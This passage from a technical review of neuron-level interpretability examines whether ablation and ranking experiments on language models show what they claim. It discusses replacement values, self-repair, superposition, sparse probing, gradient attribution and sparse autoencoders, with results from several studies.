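The neuron may even play no part in the model's normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third alone determines the output. The intervention takes a direction that mixes the first two neurons equally and replaces the hidden vector's component along it with the component from another input. The second neuron then changes by half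 the difference in the first neuron between the two inputs, which alters the output just as the third would have. Shifting individual neurons gives some protection against this, because a neuron with the same average for both values of the attribute doesn't move, but setting a neuron to −50 gives no protection.

A strong enough intervention may work on almost any part of a model. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied attention heads, which are much larger parts of a transformer than neurons. They used a probe to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in a model with 7 billion parameters, then edited those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. With a standard edit, the chosen heads did far better than random ones. But with an edit trained to work as well as possible, 16 random heads often did just as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well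 as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were about as effective, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. Random neurons may likewise have failed in the shift experiments more because of the kind of shift used than because of which neurons were shifted.

One safeguard is to compare an intervention's effect with what the network does by itself. In one example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), copying a single learned direction from one run of a model into another moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess came from a training objective that rewarded larger effects. Antverg and Belinkov also looked for strong effects when choosing the best β, although they took side effects into account.

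Another safeguard is to keep neurons within their usual range. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) did this with feed-forward units that respond to descriptions of personality traits, such as extraversion. The researchers set the top 30% of these units to very high or very low values that the units reach on real text. A probe then detected the intended trait in up to about 80% of cases, but the model's answers shifted by at most about 50%, often with changes to other traits. The probe's result is expected, because the units were chosen for how well they separate the traits. The gap between the two figures is a direct sign that the model's answer depends on more than the information the probe uses.

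Neurons selected by their effect on the output give better evidence that the model uses them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the researchers estimated how much each feed-forward unit contributed to a model's answers about the capitals of US states. They then multiplied the top unit's activation by factors from 0 to 2. For most questions, scaling this one unit could change the model's first choice from the capital ("Austin") to the state ("Texas").

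In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used real activations from other questions. Qwen3-1.7B had to answer questions in two steps, for example by identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* and then naming Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 feed-forward units from the simpler question about the main character. In 9 of 11 such questions, the model then began its answer with the intermediate step, such as "Simba". Copying 12 random units never changed the answer. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

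Even these units were often replaceable. Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 and looked for pairs of subsets that shared no units but could each change the preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, such pairs existed in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for a small Llama model and 7 of 8 for a small Gemma model. The units affect the answer at values they actually take, but in those cases no single unit is needed to change it.

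## Is setting neurons to zero a fair test of their importance?

A drop in performance after zeroing a group of neurons doesn't by itself show that they are important. "Important" could mean that the model needs them, that they are enough on their own, or that they serve one task more than others, and each claim needs its own experiment. The size of the drop also depends on the value that replaces the activations and on how the rest of the model responds.

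### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A group of neurons is necessary for a task if the model does worse without it. Dalvi's and Bau's teams tested this by removing the top-ranked neurons and measuring the loss of BLEU. A group is sufficient if the model can still do the task without any other neurons, which can be tested by keeping only the top-ranked ones. A group is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing a group chosen for another task does.

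Necessity and sufficiency can come apart completely. Suppose a network detects the past tense with neurons A and B:

| How the network uses A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both | With only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| It needs both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the first network, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. Neither row shows whether A is specific, because A might respond to every verb and matter for dozens of other tasks.

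In one experiment, Dalvi's team kept only the top 10% of neurons in the probe's input. This tests whether those neurons are sufficient for the probe, not for the translation model.

### A neuron that is always near 5

Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the text, so it carries very little information. A unit in the next layer multiplies this activation by 2, subtracts 9, and passes on the result if it is positive. The result is normally between 0.8 and 1.2. Setting the neuron to zero makes the result −9, so the unit switches off for every word, as does any other unit that relies on the neuron in this way. Holding the neuron at 5 instead would change the result by at most 0.2.

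*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that ablation can do. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Almost all the damage in this example is spoofing.

A neuron like this can make a good ranking look bad. Its average activation hardly differs between nouns and verbs, so Probeless ranking would place it near the bottom for parts of speech. Zeroing the bottom neurons would then do great damage, even though this neuron carries no information about parts of speech and its low rank is correct.

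The original LSTM experiments were less vulnerable to this problem, because every LSTM activation lies between −1 and 1, so zeroing changes it by at most 1. Zero is also a common value for GPT-2's feed-forward units, which output almost nothing when they are off. The values in the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers have no fixed limit, so zeroing one can change it by much more than 1.

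### What to put in place of zero

Researchers have proposed several other replacement values, and each rests on an assumption.

| Replacement | Value given to the neuron | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Later layers treat 0 as the absence of a signal |
| Mean | Its average over a reference text | Later layers treat the average as neutral, and the reference text is suitable |
| Resampled | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | A real activation from the wrong input does little harm of its own |
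| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage | Damage that a better constant would avoid is not a loss of information |

The mean is a poor replacement value for a neuron that is at 0 on half of all words and at 10 on the other half, because the mean is 5, a value the neuron never takes. Resampling always gives a value the neuron does take, but that value may be misleading. If a present-tense activation replaces a past-tense one, the model loses evidence for the right tense and gains evidence for the wrong one.

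Li and Janson proposed the optimised constant to keep such side effects small. Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output for input *x*, $M(x; a)$ its output with the neuron held at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of the difference. They look for

$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; E_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the input. No replacement drawn independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

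Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a popular interpretability test. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. So nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing it was spoofing. But these components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and the median one may matter little for this task, so the percentages don't show how far zeroing misjudges an important neuron.

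The optimised constant has drawbacks too. It requires a separate search for each group of neurons. On a narrow task, it can also supply information that all the examples share. If the right answer is always a name, the best constant may be one that makes names more likely. A mean computed on the same narrow set of examples has a similar flaw.

The replacement value matters even more in tests of sufficiency, because these replace nearly the whole network and the errors accumulate. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to cut a model down to the parts that one task needs. The researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they replaced the discarded parts with zeros than when they used means. The size of a "sufficient" set therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

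### Zero against the mean in five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether the choice between zero and the mean changes the conclusions of a large ablation study. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (3B), and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

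They estimated how much each feed-forward unit contributed to the answer in each of 1,000 examples per task. The estimate multiplies a gradient by the change in the unit's activation between the original prompt and an altered one with a different answer. They included a unit in the task's circuit, the set of parts they considered responsible for the task, if it was in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They used two versions of the estimate, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the procedure for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

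Their necessity score compares the circuit *S* with a random set *R* of the same size that shares no units with it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed.

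| | EAP-IG, zero | EAP-IG, mean | RelP, zero | RelP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity, single units | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap (points), single units | 29.4 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| Necessity, heads and blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Specificity gap (points), heads and blocks | 0.7 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Accuracy losses under zero ablation and mean ablation were correlated across 180 combinations of model, task and removed circuit. For single units, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. For heads and blocks, it was 0.97 with both methods. Li and Subramani conclude that their findings don't depend on using zero ablation.

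That is reassuring for large groups of feed-forward units, but less so for single neurons. These circuits contain hundreds or thousands of units, so a few whose activations are always near 5 could go unnoticed. The mean was also specific to the task and to the position in the prompt, so it preserved whatever the task's prompts share, such as the layout of a multiple-choice question. This may be why the specificity gaps are larger with the mean. If the addition circuit's activations are replaced with their averages on science questions, performance on science questions should drop less than it would with zeros.

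Circuits made of heads and blocks were necessary for their tasks but hardly specific to them. Removing another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own, because the circuits mostly contained the same feed-forward blocks. Circuits of single units were much more specific, but they included only about 4% of the units that ranked in the top 10% for an example.

Removing even the specific circuits did some general damage. The base version of Gemma 2 lost 26% to 31% of its accuracy on four tasks (addition, the colour task and both parts of ARC) when Li and Subramani removed another task's units. When they removed a task's own units, the model lost all its accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the other three.

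IOI was the exception, since removing its single-unit circuit left accuracy unchanged. Another experiment on Gemma 2 may explain why. Instead of neurons, Li and Subramani removed features, which a separately trained network extracts from the activations. Removing the 256 features shared by most IOI examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The shared features probably represent the sentence template, while those that determine the name differ from example to example. A ranking averaged over a data set could likewise miss necessary neurons if they differ from example to example.

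### When one part covers for another

Suppose neurons A and B are copies of each other, each with an activation of 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 elsewhere. A later unit adds their activations and signals "past" if the sum is above 0.5. On a past-tense verb, zeroing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the unit still signals "past". Removing one neuron at a time therefore gives A and B the same score as a neuron that does nothing, even though zeroing both removes the signal.

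Removing neurons in groups solves this problem only if the ranking puts both copies in the same group, as Probeless does. The Gaussian ranking selects only one copy, so removing its top neurons might not harm the model even though the model relies on the information they carry.

A well-known example is GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. The intact model scores the correct name 2.57 logits higher than the other one (a logit is a word's score before the model turns scores into probabilities). Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

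To find backups, Gong's team remove a known group *S* first and then test every other component *u*. They score it by how much its effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

On their measure, the area under the ROC curve, chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking heads by their individual effects scored 0.603 at finding the eight backups, and ranking them by growth scored 0.941. The method should also work for neurons, but it requires knowing which group to remove first.

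Such compensation, known as self-repair, also occurs when models complete factual statements. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred word. Often a later attention layer raised the score more than before, while late feed-forward layers that normally lower it did so less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in score.

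Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

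Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from later heads or neurons. Before choosing a word, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a contribution usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. In a small model, Rushing and Nanda show that zeroing one head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct word's score, even in cases where the head itself had been raising it. Only the rescaling could have caused this in that model.

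A paper from this month disputes that the model reacts to the damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. One or two feed-forward units in each model accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. The team moved these units in steps from their normal value towards their value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of later neurons and other directions:

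$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here λ is 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value, and $\text{own}_r$ is what the later part contributes at the midpoint. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the later part always opposes the earlier unit, and weakening the unit weakens that opposition. Of 81 later directions, 52 opposed the earlier unit and 16 reinforced it. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate values not used in the fit, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switches on only after a certain amount of damage would not give a straight line.

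Setting a unit to zero can be misleading because, on the same scale, it can reverse or amplify the unit's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a unit is at 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to the midpoint, 5, removes the difference between them. For a true statement, zero lies at λ = −5, so setting the unit to zero reverses the signal and makes it five times as large. For a false statement, zero lies at λ = 5, so the signal keeps its direction and becomes five times as large.

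Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task, at a single word of output, and chose the later directions for their link to words about truth. Their account also doesn't rule out dormant backups. Removing only a part that always works against the right answer should improve the result, while removing only a dormant backup changes nothing, and a model could contain both. On either account, the damage from removing a neuron is its own contribution minus whatever the rest of the network compensates for, and the amount of compensation may differ enough between neurons to change their ranking.

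### Units that no task can do without

Some units are essential whatever the task. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for such units in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two image-describing models with about 7 billion parameters each. They ranked the units and masked them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the output became meaningless.

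In LLaVA, masking just five units inside the feed-forward layers, three near the beginning of the network and two near the end, made the model collapse. Its perplexity on pictures of dogs rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. Masking the same five units caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, and the collapsed model also failed on text without an image. Masking four neurons at the output of the feed-forward layers was also enough to cause a collapse. Lu's team also cite research on "super weights", single weights that are critical to how a language model works.

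InstructBLIP needed 1,000 to 3,100 masked units for nine of the ten kinds of object, and more than 10,000 for trains. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA. But they ranked LLaVA's units by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by a gradient, so the different ranking methods may explain part of the gap.

Masking usually means setting to zero. If it does here, ranking units by activation size also picks the ones that masking moves furthest from their normal values. A unit always near 500 would be an extreme version of the one near 5. Holding the five units at their averages would show whether LLaVA depends on the information they carry or only on their usual level.

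Outlier units like these can make a ranking look good even when they have nothing to do with the property being ranked. Probeless compares raw averages, so a unit that averages 500 on nouns and 501 on verbs gets a higher score than one that averages 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose the top 50 neurons for parts of speech consist of LLaVA's five critical units and 45 useless ones. Removing the top 50 would destroy the model and removing the bottom 50 would do nothing, so the ranking would look excellent.

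Comparing it with random neurons would not expose the mistake. LLaVA's language model has about 352,000 such units (11,008 in each of 32 layers), so a random set of 1,000 has only about a 1.4% chance of including any of the critical five. Lu and colleagues report that masking the same number of random units had a negligible effect, though they give no figures.

### Choosing the control

No single control answers all of these objections. In this invented example, a researcher ranks neurons for addition and removes 100 at a time.

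| Neurons removed | Accuracy lost on addition (points) |
|---|---|
| Top 100 for addition | 40 |
| Random 100 from the whole network | 2 |
| Random 100, with the same number from each layer as the top 100 | 25 |
| Top 100 for an unrelated task | 10 |

The random 100 show that the damage depends on which 100 neurons are set to zero. The two founding papers lack this comparison. But the top 100 may come mostly from one or two sensitive layers, and the layer-matched set shows that layer location would explain 25 of the 40 points. The ranking's choice of neurons within those layers accounts for the other 15. Since results vary between random sets, both random rows should be averages over many draws, reported with their spread.

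Li and Subramani matched their random sets by size and by type of component, but not by layer. For single feed-forward units, matching by type changes nothing because all the units are of one type. Their circuits were mostly in the later layers, while the random units could come from any layer, so some of the necessity they report may be due to the layer rather than the units chosen within it.

Gong and colleagues used more closely matched controls to check that their backups belonged to the three removed heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the original set in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the original three, the score for finding the backups fell from about 0.94 to 0.40. The backups therefore depend on which heads are removed, rather than on how badly the model is damaged.

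The best protection against outlier units is a comparison with an unrelated task. One method is to remove the top neurons for addition and test the model on science questions as well as addition. If LLaVA's critical units were among those removed, accuracy would collapse on both tasks. But a smaller loss on the science questions could mean only that they are easier for a damaged model to answer. The other method, which Li and Subramani chose, is to test only addition and compare the effect of removing its own neurons with that of removing the neurons chosen for science questions. This keeps the difficulty constant, but the two groups of neurons should be the same size, and in their study circuit size varied between tasks. With either method, the intact model must also do better than guessing, or it will have little accuracy to lose. On Boolean logic, where guessing is right half the time,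 the base version of Gemma 2 was right on only 51% of the test examples, so removing any circuit could hardly make it worse.

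## Do neuron rankings hold up in current large language models?

The translation encoders of 2018 had between 500 and 2,000 neurons to rank, while Llama-3.1-8B, which several recent studies use, has about 459,000 feed-forward units. In models of this size, rankings based on a neuron's effect on the output have done well in ablation tests, while rankings based only on the size of activations or weights have done badly. An older objection to all these rankings is that a single neuron may be the wrong thing to rank.

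### More features than neurons

In superposition, a network represents more features, or properties of its input, than it has neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation goes up by 1 when a word is the name of a month and down by 1 when the word is inside quotation marks. A later layer can then distinguish the two features by the sign of the activation. This fails only when a month appears inside quotation marks, because the two changes cancel out. If each feature independently occurs on 1% of words, that happens once in 10,000 words.

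*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the trick depends on the features being rare and on how the later layer reads them. As two such features become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, but a purely linear readout always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In a larger network, each feature has its own direction, and the hidden vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present. A vector with 500 entries allows only 500 directions at right angles to each other. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

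The neuron that responds to both months and quotations would rank high for both properties, and zeroing it would impair the model's handling of both. If a feature's direction is spread across hundreds of neurons, perhaps none of them would rank high for that feature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. For example, if one neuron carries the sum of two signals and another carries their difference, each neuron responds to both signals, even though the network has enough neurons to represent them separately. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap, regardless of what single neurons respond to.

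### Sparse probing

Sparse probing is the closest successor to Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) for large language models. Instead of penalising large weights, as LCA does, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, allowed the probe to use at most *k* neurons:

$$\min_{\theta,\, b} \; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(z_i,\; \theta \cdot a_i + b\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\theta\rVert_0 \le k$$

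Here $a_i$ holds the activations for word *i*, $z_i$ is that word's label, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. With *k* = 1, the probe finds the best single neuron for a feature.

Trying every set of *k* neurons takes too long, so Gurnee's team used two shortcuts. The first trains a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats until *k* remain. Retraining partly solves LCA's problem with duplicates. If ten copies of a neuron each have a weight of 0.3 and five of them drop out, the other five can rise to 0.6. The second shortcut is an algorithm that provably finds the best set when *k* is small. Gurnee's team offer it as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov, who complained that a probe's score mixes up the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. However, both methods first discard all but the neurons with the largest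 difference in average activation, which is the Probeless score for a two-valued property, so the guarantee covers only the neurons that remain.

They probed the feed-forward units of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features. For phrases such as "social security", they looked for units that respond to the two words together but not to either word in other pairs. Many units passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model can still recognise "social security" because three such units respond to it and their other triggers differ. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the team observed.

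This also means that judging neurons by their most activating words can be misleading. For one unit in the smallest model, the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for the 20 strongest activations, and 16 of them were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Such a list would not reveal the unit's many other triggers.

Some features do seem to have dedicated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that respond to French text, to code in the language Go or to patent documents. Zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while the loss on other kinds of text barely changed. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so others can probably compensate for the zeroed one.

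A feature that needs several neurons isn't necessarily in superposition. A probe for athletes, for example, may need several because the model has separate neurons for different sports, each with a clear meaning. Sparse probes can also miss important neurons that duplicate information from the chosen ones. Gurnee's team suggest removing the neurons found and probing again to reveal the duplicates.

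### Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

A probe doesn't show what the model uses. Zeroing each unit separately would, but it takes one run per unit, or 459,000 runs for every prompt. Gradient-based methods estimate all these effects together. They start from a measure *m* of the output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and calculate how steeply *m* changes with each neuron's activation. The simplest score multiplies this slope by the activation.

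Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the next layer passes on its value only up to a ceiling of 1. Zeroing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. But at 2 the output is flat, so the slope is 0 and the neuron's score is 0. Integrated gradients (IG) avoids this error by averaging the slope on the way from a baseline *a′* to the actual activation *a*:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (a - a') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + t(a - a')} dt$$

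With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

Relevance-based methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RelP compute their scores in a single backward pass, whereas IG needs a separate pass for every point at which it measures the slope, usually 10 or more. RelP treats parts of the non-linear operations as constants. In the example, the layer turns a 2 into a 1, so it multiplies the activation by 0.5. RelP holds that factor fixed, which makes the slope 0.5 and the score again 1.

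These scores require a choice of output but no linguistic labels. They are approximations, so researchers sometimes use them only to draw up a shortlist. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) used a gradient score to choose 2,000 candidates per layer in three Llama-3 models. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its value from a different sum and kept the 200 units per layer with the largest measured effect. They did this separately for sums written as equations, Python code and word problems. The three lists overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 units per layer, and less as lower-ranked units were included.

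When a model solved an arithmetic problem in one format but failed it in another, Naganna's team copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the shared circuit's state causes the failures, because the copied activations come from late layers in a run that had already found the answer, and copying them may have just transferred that answer.

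### Neurons or learned directions?

If features lie along directions that mix many neurons, one could look for the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of learned features, of which only a few may be active at a time:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W(x - b_1) + b_2\right), \qquad \hat{x} = D f + b_1$$

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and there are usually several times as many features as entries in *x*. One could rank these features instead of neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, present such methods as a promising alternative to explaining single neurons, whose responses may mix unrelated patterns. The "social security" units are a good example of such neurons.

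SAEs have their own weaknesses. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, which leaves part of what the model computes in an error term that nobody can interpret. An SAE may also split one feature of the model into several. Shi and colleagues cite a study of SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score is weak evidence that the learned directions are the ones the model uses.

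*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared the two kinds of unit directly. The test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb must be "have" and not "has". The researchers ranked the units, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others of the same kind with their averages. They scored the kept set *C* by the share of the model's preference for the right verb that survived:

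$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference that remains when every unit is set to its average. They also removed the kept set and checked that the preference disappeared.

Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer. With units from inside the layer, the sets needed were about 100 times smaller. Under IG rankings, the sets of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than the sets of neurons. RelP rankings closed this gap, and about 200 feed-forward units were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests. Part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage therefore came from poor rankings.

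The researchers report that tests on addition in two Gemma 2 models, with SAEs from another collection, support the same conclusions. But the agreement test covers a single grammatical contrast in simple template sentences. Agreement is also a frequent, useful feature, the kind that should get dedicated units if superposition works as theorists think. And a small set of neurons isn't always easy to understand. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful.

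Good evidence now supports using individual neurons to find the parts of a model that drive an output, and this needs no extra training. The case for learned directions is stronger when the aim is to explain what a unit means, because a neuron can be essential to the phrase "social security" and still respond to many other phrases.

### A ranking can be stable and wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven ranking methods on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the rows of all attention and feed-forward weight matrices together, so the ranking covered more than the feed-forward units. Each row produces one output number. They set rows and their biases to zero without retraining, starting with either the least or the most important, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

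One ranking used the average absolute value of the weights. Another, Wanda, multiplied each weight's absolute value by the typical size of its input. A third used the average absolute output of the row. The others were LRP, IG, a consensus of the two, and a random order. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30% of rows removed. Stability is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and scores computed from 128.

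| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity, least important 30% removed | Perplexity, most important 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows ranked unimportant by mean activation gives an even higher perplexity. Removing the same number of rows using IG's ranking gives a perplexity of 98, which still indicates serious damage. With the consensus ranking, average accuracy on eight standard tasks was 39%, compared with about 28% for a model reduced to guessing.

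The two most stable rankings are also the worst. Stability shows only that a ranking would come out much the same with more text. Sorting the rows by their position in the file, for example, would be perfectly stable but tell us nothing about what the rows do. Wanda comes close to this because the weights are fixed and only the typical input sizes can vary with the text. A gradient varies more from sample to sample because it depends on what the model is predicting, but it also carries information about what the row does. The stability test was also easy to pass, because the 8 samples were among the 128. Resampling, which Yan's team use to check explanations of neurons, would likewise catch a noisy ranking but not one that is consistently wrong.

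Zeroing rows whose output is already small can do this much harm because later layers may amplify that output. An output of 0.1 that a later layer multiplies by 100 has more effect than an output of 5 that it multiplies by 0.01. Pooling rows across layers may add to the harm. If a layer's activations are smaller overall, most of its rows land at the bottom of the list, and the ablation removes nearly the whole layer. LCA has the same weakness when it pools neurons from layers with different scales.

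Eswar's team judge a ranking by the gap between the two perplexities, and by that measure LRP is the best. The gap is a poor guide here because every model in the last column does worse than uniform guessing, and a perplexity of 8 million instead of 1 million mostly means that the model is more confidently wrong. The lower end of the ranking separates the methods better.

In a layer-matched control, the researchers removed as many rows from each layer as IG does but chose them at random within the layer. Perplexity was 1,301, compared with 98 when IG chose the rows, so IG picks the right rows as well as the right layers. The same control for LRP gave 459, which is better than LRP's own 830. On this evidence, LRP's success at finding dispensable rows in this model comes from how it divides them among the layers, and its choice within each layer may even do harm.

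Removing only the rows that both LRP and IG place in their bottom 30% gave the lowest perplexity, 10.7. Agreement between the methods may well be a good sign that a row can be removed safely, but fewer rows are on both lists than on either one, and removing fewer rows does less damage anyway. Eswar and colleagues do not claim that the top rows are necessary or unique, since different sets of rows can have the same effect.

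### Finding groups that work together

A ranking lists neurons individually, but many neurons work in groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a ranking as a first step in finding such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they scored every feed-forward unit at the last token by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the top five units in each layer. They then linked units that appeared together on these lists more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities of up to 128 units.

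They tested the communities on new prompts by measuring the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities for the next token don't change and grows as they move apart. Within a chosen set of layers, a community had to pass three tests:

- Zeroing the community changes the prediction (divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing all the other units in those layers barely changes it (at most 0.2).
- Zeroing the whole set of layers changes it (at least 0.7).

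The third test rules out layers that don't matter for the prompt, where keeping any group would look sufficient. In the second and third tests, the researchers left in place a few units that rank high on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One community of six units in six layers makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing these units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random units changed most predictions very little. Keeping only these six units and four of the always-active ones, out of 86,016 units in those layers, gave a divergence of 0.053.

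Ranking the six units by single ablations would be misleading, as a test on 100 of these prompts shows. With everything else in the six layers zeroed, removing any one of the units left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Yet the strongest unit alone recovers most of the behaviour, lowering the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

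Shilov and colleagues also repeated the search with other scores, using a million prompts. They measured how many of about 852,000 prompts had a community that passed all three tests.

| Score used to choose the top units | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
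| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

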